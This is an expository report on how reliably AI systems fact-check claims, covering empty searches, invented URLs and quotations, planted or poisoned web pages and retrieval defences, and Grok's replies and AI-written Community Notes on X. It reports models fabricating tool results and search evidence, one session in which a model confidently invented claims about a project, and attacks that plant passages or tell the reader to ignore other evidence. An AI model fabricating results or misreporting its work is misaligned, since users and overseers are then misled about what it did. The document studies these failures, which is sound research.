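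DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment supports the claim about access better than the claim about reasoning, because a model that copies a rating does not have to weigh any evidence. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary for general readers, reports that accuracy improved by 233 percent. That number is the average relative rise in macro-F1, and very low starting scores inflate it. The search version of GPT-4o started at 0.76 and improved by 21 percent.

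The models were also poor at recognizing when the summaries lacked the matching article. They rated about nine in ten claims, and when they abstained, it was seldom on a claim for which retrieval had failed. This measure is rough, since a model may know the answer anyway or find it in a related summary. GPT-4o mini scored lower with search added to the summaries (0.81) than with the summaries alone (0.89), but the search version is a separate model and may differ in other ways.

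Open web search did not help GPT-4o check legal claims in one test. In *CaseFacts* (January 2026), Putta, Devasier and Li gave the model 500 claims about US Supreme Court law, written in everyday language. It had to label each claim as supported, refuted or based on a ruling the court had since overruled, and name the cases that settled it. Its verdict accuracy was 60.0 percent without search and 57.4 percent with it, compared with 56 percent for always answering "supported".

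The drop amounts to 13 claims and could be due to chance. The score for naming the right cases also fell, from 0.232 to 0.212, partly because the test accepted only cases from a list of 3,299 and the search sometimes returned others. It is safer to conclude that search did not help. Putta and colleagues blame loosely related cases among the results, which the search may have returned partly because everyday language differs from legal language. For example, a claim that the Supreme Court banned school prayer uses different words from the ruling, which concerned state officials composing an official prayer. PolitiFact's articles, by contrast, are easy to find because they repeat the claim they check.

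### Results that no search returned

When a search finds nothing, a model may also invent what it should have found. Researchers have studied this mostly with other tools (outside programs that a model can call, such as databases). In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (September 2026), Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The tool never returned a usable value. In one example it returned the string "#Zx!!", and a model might then report a balance of $4,182.30 or give "#Zx!!" as the balance.

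The team counted an answer as misleading if it presented such a value without a warning, or if it declined for an invented reason, such as a policy against revealing balances. Under a typical set of instructions, 14.1 percent of 688 answers were misleading. The rate depended almost entirely on how the tool reported the failure. None of the 172 answers were misleading when the tool returned an error message, compared with 7 of 86 when it returned an empty result and 39 of 86 when it reported success but had blacked out the value.

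In the test by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o gave a verdict after 65 percent of its empty searches. A model can guess whether a claim is true, and may even have learned the answer in training, but it has no basis for guessing the balance of a fictional account. This difference may be why GPT-4o's behavior looks worse in this test. Both results point to the same weakness. The system doesn't flag an empty list of search results as a failure, so the model has to detect it unaided.

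Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the model's instructions, requiring it to mark the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. Misleading answers fell from 14.1 to 0.9 percent. The developer of a fact-checker could do the same for searches, but this would probably catch irrelevant results less easily, because a search that returns them looks successful.

Sometimes the model doesn't run the tool at all. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined records from 13 older models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that worked with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, between 0 and 42.5 percent of the records contained results from a tool that had never run. Much of this happened because the program running the models let them write a tool request and a final answer in the same reply, then accepted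 the answer without carrying out the request. Stopping the model after each request until the result came back would remove this cause.

*AgentAM* (2026) is an engineering agent for metal 3D printing. In runs where its model called no tool, it wrote an imitation of a tool call 80.4 percent of the time. In 17.5 percent of these runs it also invented a result, in one case with a confidence interval. A more neutral prompt stopped the imitation calls but not the invented numbers. Of 505 answers to requests for the tool's predictions, 90 percent still gave predictions or recommended settings, and none mentioned that the tool was unavailable. These rates come from a specialized setting and do not carry over to news claims, but they show why a transcript that appears to contain a search does not prove that one took place.

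### Invented addresses and quotations

Web addresses are easier to test than claims about a search, because anyone can try to open them. In April 2026, Rao and colleagues reported rates of invented addresses between 3 and 13 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent had the highest rate. It cited 113 addresses per report on average, of which about 15 had probably never existed. A user who opened three at random would have about a two-in-three chance of missing all the invented ones.

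Most of the failed addresses from OpenAI's deep research agent were dead links, which suggests it found real pages through an outdated index. For GPT-4.1 and three other OpenAI models, none of the failed addresses had an archive record, so those models may have written the addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results. Outsiders cannot see enough of the systems to confirm this.

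Rao and colleagues also tested three newer models on questions written by specialists. The share of web addresses that failed to open, including dead links, was 4.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 percent for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rates also varied by subject; Claude's was 4.0 percent in mathematics and 17.4 percent in medicine. All three models' rates fell below 1 percent when they could use a link-checking program and correct themselves.

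A link that opens may still lead to a page that does not contain what the model attributes to it. Rao and colleagues treat invented quotations as a separate problem and do not measure how common they are. In one incident they list, the AI search engine Perplexity attributed invented reviews to named doctors. A link check cannot catch an invented quotation attributed to a real page, so a person or program has to search the page for the quoted words.

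### One invented article and three kinds of judge

The Eastmere claim that the council closed two library branches is true. If the fact-checker's search returns an empty list, the model might still answer "refuted" and cite an invented Eastmere Gazette article, with an address and the quotation "Both branches will remain open." Whether a judge can detect the fabrication depends on what it receives and, for a packet judge, also on who assembled the packet.

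| Judge | What it receives | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | The verdict, the quotation and the address | Approves, since the quotation refutes the claim |
| Packet judge, packet written by the fact-checker | The same, plus the invented article as a passage | Approves |
| Packet judge, packet copied from the search log | The same, plus the empty list | Can flag the quotation as missing from the results |
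| Searching judge | The same as the verdict-only judge, plus the live web | Can try the address and look for other evidence |

The verdict-only judge can tell an invented quotation from a real one only if it already knows about the Eastmere libraries. Gurram measured how much judges in a similar position miss. He secretly changed one detail in a model's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester, so the tool returned information about the wrong city. A program that compared the answers with the correct tool output showed that the change raised the error rate by 22.0 percentage points. A panel of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, which saw the answers and a short description of each task but not the correct output, detected a rise of only 2.5 points.

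People did no better with the same material. Three annotators reviewed 100 of Gurram's records, and their majority verdict differed from the program's on 18. In eight of those, the model had described a plausible result without running any tool, and the annotators had accepted it.

The two packet judges differ only in where their packet comes from. If the fact-checking model writes the packet, it can include evidence it invented, and the judge will find that the verdict follows from that evidence. If ordinary code copies the packet from the search engine's reply, the model can't add to it. Sethi and colleagues gave their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, what the tool had returned. In a sample of 30 answers that people had also labeled, it caught all ten fabrications. Ten is a small number, but the task is easy for a judge with the right record.

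The searching judge can try to open the address, but a page that fails to open may still exist. In the self-correction test by Rao and colleagues, the check was inconclusive for about a fifth of the addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, often because the site blocked automated visitors or required payment. When the researchers opened a sample of 600 such pages in a real browser, 89 percent existed. A judge that treats every unopened page as a fabrication would raise many false alarms.

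This judge would do better to look for evidence of the closures themselves, in the library register or the council's minutes. But if its own search also returns nothing, it may treat the lack of results as proof that the branches stayed open, as GPT-4o seems to have done with its empty lists. The fact-checker and the judge would then both wrongly answer "refuted" because their searches found nothing.

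### Newer agents

Most of these figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Caulfield's run on 82 photos from X in November 2026 is evidence that a newer agent can find sources few people would think to look for. One post presented a picture of two children in a shop as Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent could not read SynthID, Google DeepMind's hidden watermark for AI-made images, so it had to look for other evidence.

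It found a March 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified copies of the game's Xbox edition on the shelf behind the boy and found the publisher's announcement that this edition would reach North American stores in June 2005. Either finding is enough to discredit the caption.

Another post showed the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent traced the picture to a film-set photograph that an Australian news site had published in February 2023. In that photograph, Cena wore a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. The agent matched the two images by the paper in his hand, a truck's taillight and a white car in the background. A reader can open the pages these reports rely on and compare them with the photo, whereas Factually's articles had relied on the absence of evidence in nine pages.

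But Caulfield chose the examples because they impressed him. All of them involve an altered or AI-made picture, so they don't show how often the agent calls an authentic photo fake or abstains when it should. Many of the 82 reports drew on older fact-checks of the same or similar images, which makes the task easier, as it did for GPT-4o on PolitiFact's claims. Caulfield does not name the underlying model, and he writes that humans still need to validate the output.

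The sample is also too small to establish a very low error rate. Caulfield does not claim that all 82 reports were free of errors, but even if they were, the true error rate could be as high as 3.6 percent, because an agent with that rate would still get 82 reports in a row right about one time in twenty. A service that checks 10,000 photos a day would then produce about 360 wrong reports daily. A stronger test would include plenty of authentic photos and have people check the same photos without having seen the agent's reports.

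Newer models still invent things. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a working session in September 2026 with Claude Fable 5, then one of the strongest models available. The model made accurate tables from a researcher's result files, but it also misdescribed what one of the project's programs did, wrongly said that the paper lacked a certain kind of test question, and based an analysis of likely reviewer objections on a structure it had not checked. It presented these claims as confidently as the measured numbers.

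The researcher noticed inconsistencies in the model's account of the experiment, challenged it, and checked the source documents instead of trusting the model's assurances. The model then acknowledged that it had made the statements up. A single session can't show how often this happens, but a reader who had tested the model's reliability by checking its tables would have found every number correct.

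## False pages planted in search results

A planted page can pass both a link check and a search for the quoted words, because it exists and contains them.

In early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team at the University of Gothenburg posted two blog entries and two papers about bixonimania, an eye condition they had made up. The papers' acknowledgments included colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper included a statement that it was made up. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" by April, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of these answers were to questions about discolored eyelids that did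 not mention bixonimania.

Some scientists also cited the papers, apparently without reading them. A fact-checker looking for confirmation could then have found a paper by other authors, even though the information about the disease still came from a single source. These chatbots are now old, and almost nothing else on the web mentioned bixonimania, so the case doesn't show how well a planted page competes with accurate ones.

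### One false document in three

To measure how false pages affect a fact-checker, researchers have to control what it reads. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a test with 638 claims about politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday knowledge. The name refers to generative engine optimization, the practice of making web pages more visible to AI search tools. Human annotators settled the label for each claim, using five labels from "true" to "false" and a sixth for "uncertain". Each fact-checker gets the same three documents about a claim, and the team replaces none, one, two or all three of them with false ones. The claim and its label stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the documents.

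The team compared four methods, each running on GPT-5.4 and on DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

- Direct asks the model for a verdict in a single step.
- SAFE, the Google system, checks the claim fact by fact.
- STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages.
- RAFTS writes one argument for the claim and one against it, and a judge decides between them.

The table shows the percentage of exactly correct verdicts with GPT-5.4. The false documents were real articles with a decisive fact changed, which reduced accuracy more on average than the other three kinds tested.

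| Method | No false documents | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50.2 | 38.7 | 33.2 | 18.2 |
| SAFE | 49.2 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| STEEL | 53.9 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 6.3 |
| RAFTS | 51.7 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 9.1 |

The four methods score within five points of one another when all the documents are clean, and a developer would probably choose STEEL. When one document is altered, their scores differ by almost 30 points and the single-step method does best. RAFTS falls from second place to last, despite its built-in judge. Testing only with clean documents doesn't reveal this difference, because a method that weighs documents against each other can then score the same as one that accepts every document as true.

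Exact scores exaggerate the fall because they give no credit for near misses. Wang and colleagues also calculated scores with partial credit, giving three quarters of a point for a verdict one step away from the right label and half a point for two steps. On that measure, one altered document lowered RAFTS from 82.5 to 61.4 and Direct from 77.2 to 69.8. Most of RAFTS's wrong verdicts were therefore probably one or two steps off, such as "half true" for a true claim, rather than complete reversals. This might be expected because RAFTS always argues both sides, and a single altered document gives the wrong side something to cite.

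The losses also depended on the model and the kind of false document. On DeepSeek, RAFTS fell only from 49.8 to 31.5 percent with one altered article. On GPT-5.4, STEEL scored 53.3 percent when two of the three documents told the reader to ignore all other evidence, while Direct scored 7.5 percent. But altered facts still reduced STEEL's accuracy. With clean documents on DeepSeek, SAFE used about four times as much text per correct verdict as Direct, yet it lost more accuracy when one article was altered.

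When all three documents are false, both the model and a packet judge that reads the same documents can check them only against their own memory.

### How often planted pages get through

One false document in three is a high share, and GPE does not measure how often a real search would return that many. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports a test of ten live AI search platforms. The researchers published three posts on each of ten invented, harmless topics and asked the platforms about those topics every day for a week. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4 percent cited one of the posts and 28.8 percent repeated a marker from the posts' content. Perplexity and two Chinese assistants, Doubao and Yuanbao, cited the posts most often, and DeepSeek never did.

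*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) appears to describe the same study. Four tools that search the English-language web cited one invented concept within a week but did not pick up most of the other topics. As with bixonimania, no accurate pages competed with the invented ones, so the rates should be lower for claims with wide coverage.

Shopping questions give a rough idea of what happens when false pages compete with genuine ones. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test by the company Podqi in which chatbots answered questions about some 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57 percent recommended it and only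 9 percent warned the shopper away from it.

### True pages that answer a different question

A true page can also mislead, so removing every false page would not solve the problem. In a test from August 2026, one question was how many new academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024, and the right answer was 123. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, added pages to the search results that correctly gave 108 as the figure for 2023. The research agent Tongyi DeepResearch answered 108, while Gemini 3 Flash answered 123.

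The team tested these two models and GPT-5 mini on 100 questions from each of four collections, with three runs per question. They mixed ten of the pages with the ordinary results for each search, rather than publishing them, and the agent saw the ten results closest to its query. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average across the 12 pairs of model and collection, and the drop was statistically clear in six pairs. The largest drop was 17.3 points, for Tongyi on the xbench collection, where Gemini lost only 3.3. The added pages appeared in both models' search results, but in a sample of 100 runs each, Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs and Gemini in two.

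On another collection, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0 to 52.3 percent. The neighboring answer sometimes served as a clue, as when Gemini had to name the hero of a video game and the added pages supplied the game's title. Some of the pages were also less accurate than intended. In a sample of 40 neighboring answers, all were wrong for the original question, but three reviewers confirmed only 34 as correct for the neighboring question.

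The Eastmere council could cause the same mistake without intending to mislead anyone. Suppose the evidence packet contains its press release announcing a 40 percent cut to the fund for new books. The release is genuine and the figure is correct, so a judge that checks only whether the source is true will approve the verdict that the whole library budget fell by 40 percent. To catch the error, the judge has to check whether the source covers the same budget, year and quantity as the claim.

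Zhang and colleagues tried such an instruction on GPT-5 mini, telling it to keep the question's exact conditions in mind and to work out what each piece of evidence supports before using it. The share of responses that copied the neighboring answer fell from 20.7 to 14.3 percent. But accuracy with the added pages rose only from 52.0 to 53.7 percent, still far below the figure of about 64 percent without them. Strict matching can also make a judge reject usable evidence, as the larger Qwen judge did when a passage about the bacon attack left out the attackers' names.

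### Four copies of one report

Suppose a search for the claim that Eastmere cut its library budget by 40 percent returns ten pages. Four reword a single false report. Three give the correct figure of 8 percent: the adopted budget, a newspaper article that quotes it, and a report by an auditor who examined the council's payments. The other three describe the libraries and don't mention the budget.

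| Method | What it counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of pages | 4 for the claim, 3 against | Supported |
| Independent origins | 1 for the claim, 2 against | Refuted |
| Second judge, same search engine, counting pages | The same 4 and 3 | Supported, so it approves the first verdict |

Counting the copies as independent reports can make an unlikely claim look likely. Assume the claim starts at even odds and each independent report triples the odds of whatever it states. If all seven pages count as independent, four support the claim and three contradict it, so the odds are 3⁴ / 3³ = 3 to 1 in favor, or a probability of 75 percent. If each origin counts only once, one supports the claim and two contradict it, so the odds are 3 / 3² = 1 to 3, or a probability of 25 percent.

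The second judge's agreement should not change either number, because both judges read the same pages. A judge from another company would have the same problem, even if the two models otherwise tended to make different mistakes. A second judge can help if it traces the four pages to their common source or finds evidence that the first search missed.

Without the auditor's report, there would be one origin on each side. The fact-checker would then have to consider what kind of source each origin is, and the adopted budget settles the figure. Counting origins also fails if several of them are fake.

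Finding the origins is the hard part. GPE includes a map that links 11,313 pieces of evidence to 4,120 publishers, which would help a fact-checker notice that two pages come from the same publisher. But different publishers can copy the same report. Counting origins has a clear benefit in the example, but Wang and colleagues did not measure whether doing so, or using the map, improves verdicts. They offer the map for future research.

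### Limiting the influence of a few pages

Another defense tries to stop a small number of pages from deciding the verdict. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model answers the question separately from each page.
2. A smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The program keeps the largest set of pages whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with pages that the search engine ranked higher.
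4. The language model answers the question again from that set.

Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of keeping a planted page shrinks rapidly as the number of pages grows, provided that at most a fifth of the pages are planted and the contradiction checks are accurate enough. With perfect checks, the method works as long as fewer than half the pages are planted.

In the Eastmere example, fewer than half of the pages are false, but the method would still fail. The three pages that don't mention the budget are consistent with both the false report and the correct figure. The program would therefore keep a set of seven pages that includes the false report over a set of six that includes the correct figure. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the answers from honest pages contradict those from planted ones.

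Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tested ReliabilityRAG and an earlier method, RobustRAG, on general-knowledge questions with five passages each. The planted passages used different wording but supported the same wrong answer. With either defense, the model gave that answer in 22.8 percent of cases with one planted passage, 51.9 percent with two and 59.1 percent with three. Two planted passages out of five exceed the one-fifth limit in the main proof, so the result does not contradict it.

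Across all cases in which at least one planted passage reached the model, the defenses reduced how often it gave the planted answer only from 57.6 to 51.2 percent. When there was no attack, they lowered its accuracy from 32.8 to 21.6 percent. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and old, so its absolute scores are a poor guide to current systems. But a stronger model could make the same mistake if it treats agreement among passages as proof that they are independent.

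### Filters that look for planted passages

Li and colleagues built a filter, CoordGuard, that treats agreement among passages as a warning sign. It measures how similar in meaning the passages are to one another and to the question, then removes the group that stands out most. In its strictest mode, it cut the rate of planted answers from 57.6 to 16.7 percent, but accuracy without an attack fell from 32.8 to 19.2 percent because honest reports of the same event also resemble one another. A milder version that acts only on unusually suspicious groups kept accuracy without an attack at 31.5 percent, with a planted-answer rate of 33.1 percent.

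A filter from November 2026 is based on almost the opposite assumption. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) first measured the damage from planted sentences in two collections of claims and web reports. In the worst case, they made up 7.4 percent of the training evidence but 35.2 percent of what the search retrieved, and the fact-checker's F1 score fell by 46.9 percent, from 0.280 to 0.148.

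The GLAD filter takes 20 retrieved passages and discards the ten that differ most from the others in meaning and wording. It removed between 70 and 86 percent of the planted sentences. Discarding ten at random would remove about half, so the improvement over chance is smaller than those figures suggest. GLAD still recovered 73 to 80 percent of the lost F1 on LIAR-RAW, the harder collection, and made little difference when nothing was planted. An older filter, RAGDefender, found only 27 to 38 percent of the planted sentences, although its developers had reported 94 percent against a cruder attack.

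Qazi and colleagues planted sentences only in the fact-checker's training evidence and tested it on claims with clean evidence. Their results therefore show how well GLAD protects training, not how well it protects a verdict when a live search returns planted pages. The researchers also used a small classifier as the fact-checker and did not design the planted sentences to evade the filter.

Of the ten Eastmere pages, GLAD would tend to keep the four copies, because they resemble one another, and might discard the budget document. CoordGuard would be more likely to remove the copies, but it could also remove four honest reports. Before choosing between them, a developer would need to know whether planted pages usually form a minority or the largest group in the search results.

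### Earlier fact-checks and warnings about sources

False claims often return, so a professional fact-checker may already have checked one. In *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025), a model acting as a research assistant had to decide whether to include a deceptive document in a summary for its user. There were 60 fictional cases, ten each about charities, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. Schlichtkrull tested 19 models under four conditions: with no help, with a sentence refuting the document, with a critical note about its source, and with both. The table gives the percentage of deceptive documents that three of the models included in their summaries, and the average for all 19.

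| Model | No help | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7 | 15.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0 | 45.0 | 25.0 | 6.7 |
| Command R+ | 98.3 | 76.7 | 38.3 | 31.7 |
| Average of all 19 | 88 | 39 | 15 | 5 |

The source warning worked better than the fact-check on average, and larger models were not consistently safer. Both had large effects, but the test conditions were close to a best case. Schlichtkrull wrote the fact-checks and warnings for the test, so the models did not have to find them or work out whether they were correct. Every document was also deceptive, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The experiment doesn't show how many honest documents a model would reject because of mistaken warnings.

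Schlichtkrull suggests that AI fact-checkers consult a database of published fact-checks, which are harder to plant than ordinary web pages. A published verdict can still be wrong, as PolitiFact's was about the Nobel ceremony. For a new claim, the system has to gather its own evidence, and Schlichtkrull warns that attackers can plant material in the sources it searches.

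## Fact-checking on X: Grok's replies and AI-written Community Notes

X, the social network formerly Twitter, has two kinds of AI fact-checking. Users can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true, and Grok replies in public without anyone reviewing the answer first. AI systems also write Community Notes, which are short corrections with sources. X shows a note under a post only after enough users who normally disagree have rated it helpful.

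### An answer within a minute

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected a random tenth of the replies in which users asked Grok a question such as "is this true" in January and February 2026. The sample implies about 8,000 such questions a day. The sample covered 29,294 posts after the researchers removed deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Of these posts, 84.4 percent had no Community Note of any kind, and only 3.3 percent had one on display. Displayed notes appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

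Note writers concentrate on popular posts, so the gap in coverage is smaller when measured by audience. Posts with at least a proposed note made up 15.6 percent of the total but had 33.6 percent of the likes. Part of the gap exists because X never displays notes confirming that a post is accurate, although contributors can write them. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts, and raters marked these helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading. A reader who doubts a genuine video can get a confirmation from Grok but not from a Community Note. This matters because Grok rated true 51.4 percent of the posts on which it gave a true-or-false verdict. Even among posts it rated false, only 7.0 percent had a note on display.

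Grok's replies give the reader little to check. Only 30.4 percent named a source or included a link. Another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted the replies into these categories, so the shares are approximate.

### How often Grok is right

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared Grok's replies from 2025 with professional fact-checkers' ratings of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5 percent of the time, and the professionals agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time. Versions of Grok that developers can use outside X agreed with the professionals more often, at a rate not significantly lower than the professionals' agreement with one another. Wack and Warren cite a later version of the study with 188 posts, in which the figures were 57.9 percent for Grok-3 and 59.3 percent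 for the professionals.

These percentages measure agreement rather than accuracy. The professionals agreed with each other on only 59.3 percent of posts, so their labels are not a reliable answer key. They chose between "true", "false" and "uncertain". If mistakes were independent and split evenly between the two wrong labels, each professional would be right about 75 percent of the time and Grok about 73 percent. This is only a rough guide, because real mistakes probably cluster on difficult posts, but it suggests that Grok-3's accuracy was closer to a single professional's than the 57.9 percent figure seems to imply.

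Wack and Warren also had a search model from another company, Perplexity, check a sample of the claims Grok had judged, without showing it Grok's verdicts. It agreed with 291 of 400 true-or-false verdicts, contradicted 64, and rated the other 45 claims mixed or could not settle them. At least one of the two models must be wrong on each of the 64. The researchers acknowledge that both may also be wrong on some of the 291.

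Grok sometimes contradicts itself about the same post. The published counts imply that it rated 233 posts both "true" and "false". At most 4,530 posts received more than one such rating, so at least 5 percent of those got contradictory answers.

Grok made serious errors about the war in Iran. On February 28, 2026, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, killing 160 children and five staff members. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found that within 24 hours Grok had placed one video of the aftermath in both Pakistan and Kabul, linking it to a different past attack each time. Grok later told some users, correctly, that the video came from Minab. Its wrong answers would have supported users who, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, were claiming at the time that the strike had never happened and that the footage was propaganda. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) reports that Grok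 also said a photo of the victims' graves was taken in Jakarta and that an AI-made video of a missile attack on Israel was real.

Grok also gave correct answers about the war, often by relying on professional fact-checkers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted 560 mentions of Factnameh, the group's own Persian-language fact-checking service, in Grok's replies by April 8. There were three on the day before the war and 147 on the day it began. A reply that mentions Factnameh may still be wrong, and ASL19 reports no error rate. But the examples fit the finding by DeVerna and colleagues that models do much better when they can find a published fact-check.

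Newer versions of Grok still make such errors. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that in September, Grok repeatedly said an altered photo from a White House dinner was authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the photo, and Microsoft's Copilot found the evidence insufficient. Checking with a second model would have helped, but X does not require this before Grok replies.

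Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (*Asking Grok*, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025 and found that an answer rarely reached anyone beyond the user who had asked. A false Community Note could do more damage than a false reply because X displays it to everyone who sees the post.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A simple average would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. X therefore uses an algorithm that separates a note's general appeal from its appeal to one side. It models each rating as:

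rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is how generous rater u tends to be, and iₙ is the note's helpfulness score. fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from past ratings, and fₙ is the note's position on the same scale. In practice, this scale closely matches the political left and right.

Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for all of them. They rate two notes:

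| | Average from the 80 | Average from the 20 | Overall average | Helpfulness score iₙ | Note's viewpoint fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Note B has the higher average, but much of its support comes from one side. The main threshold for display is a helpfulness score of 0.40, which only Note A meets. A note's viewpoint score must also be between −0.5 and 0.5, and X applies several other conditions.

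The algorithm also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that this is equivalent to adding about nine imaginary ratings with no helpfulness. If r is the score a note would reach with unlimited ratings of the same kind, its score after k ratings is:

iₙ = r × k / (k + 8.97)

With r at 0.5, Note A would score 0.26 after ten ratings and would need 36 ratings to reach the threshold. This protects readers from notes that a few friends have approved, but it also holds back many well-liked notes. X shows about 9 percent of all notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte reconstructed the scores of 529,847 notes that failed only the main threshold. A third of them would have passed if they had received more ratings like those they already had.

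Agreement across viewpoints is harder to fake than a majority, but it can be done. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20 percent of raters, acting together, could keep a helpful note off the site. Other research found that well-placed accounts could pretend to represent both sides.

### What an AI writer must do to submit notes

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains the rules and describes the largest writer, the Community Writer. All six researchers work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which built this writer and runs X. Most of their figures cover June 2–29, 2026.

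A new AI writer must pass three tests, based on its 50 most recent trial notes:

1. At least 95 percent of the notes must have links that open.
2. An automatic classifier must find at least 98 percent free of harassment and abuse.
3. The notes must score well enough on ClaimOpinion, a small language model that predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion.

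The third test compares the trial notes with notes that X has already displayed. At least 30 percent of the trial notes must score above the bottom fifth of displayed notes, and no more than 30 percent may score below the bottom twentieth. This is a lenient standard, since 80 percent of displayed notes score above the first mark by definition. Of the 52 accounts that submitted enough trial notes, 47 passed. The other five failed on ClaimOpinion.

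After admission, ratings determine how many notes the writer may submit each day. The limit depends mainly on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes

If raters find 18 of a writer's last 100 notes helpful and three unhelpful, and leave 79 undecided, the writer's hit rate is 15 percent (18 minus three, out of 100), which allows up to 200 notes a day. The daily limit is 50 at a hit rate of 10 percent and 500 at 20 percent. It drops to two if raters find at least eight of the writer's last ten decided notes unhelpful. Because the limit depends on ratings, a false note that raters like raises it as much as a true one would, and an accurate note they disagree about lowers the hit rate.

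### From a post to a note

The Community Writer follows the same rules as other AI writers. It receives posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether the post is true. The broadest feed has about 24,000 posts a day. A program then predicts which posts will get a displayed note and keeps only 17 percent of that feed.

Two models research the remaining posts on the web and on X: Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, a version with extra training on Community Notes data. Each can write up to three drafts or decline to write one. ClaimOpinion picks each model's best draft, which then goes through a series of "rejectors", models that screen out weak notes:

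- The Helpfulness Rejector is a Grok model that can search for evidence. Its training taught it to predict whether raters will find a note helpful.
- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, and looks for repeated mistakes.
- The Screenshot Rejector handles posts with pictures or video. It compares the post with images of the pages that the note cites. If a note claims that a photo is old, for example, a cited page must contain the same photo.
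- The Revision Rejector blocks a second note on the same post unless it differs meaningfully from the first.

This screening removes most drafts. On the broadest feed, the models drafted notes for 76,787 posts and submitted notes on 8,981 of them (11.7 percent). Human contributors then rate the submitted notes.

Another program checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, in clear cases after only three ratings. Deletion saves raters' time and can also benefit the writer under the formula. A deleted note still counts towards the total, but it does not count as unhelpful if the writer deletes it before raters reject it.

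### What each filter measures

Suppose a user correctly posts that Eastmere cut its library budget by 8 percent. An AI writer drafts a note stating that the cut was 40 percent and links to the council's press release, which is about the fund for new books.

| Filter | What it measures | Effect on the false note |
|---|---|---|
| Link test | Whether the cited page opens | None, because the press release exists |
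| Abuse classifier | Whether the wording is abusive | None, because the note is polite |
| ClaimOpinion | Whether raters will probably find the text relevant and neutral | Probably none |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Whether raters will probably approve the note | May stop it if a search finds the adopted budget |
| Recent Context Rejector | Whether the note repeats a recent failure | None, unless a similar note has failed |
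| Screenshot Rejector | Whether the cited pages support a note about a post with media | None, because the post is only text |
| Deletion program | Whether the first ratings predict failure | Depends on the first raters |
| Human ratings and algorithm | Whether people with different views find the note helpful | Stops it if enough raters notice the mistake |

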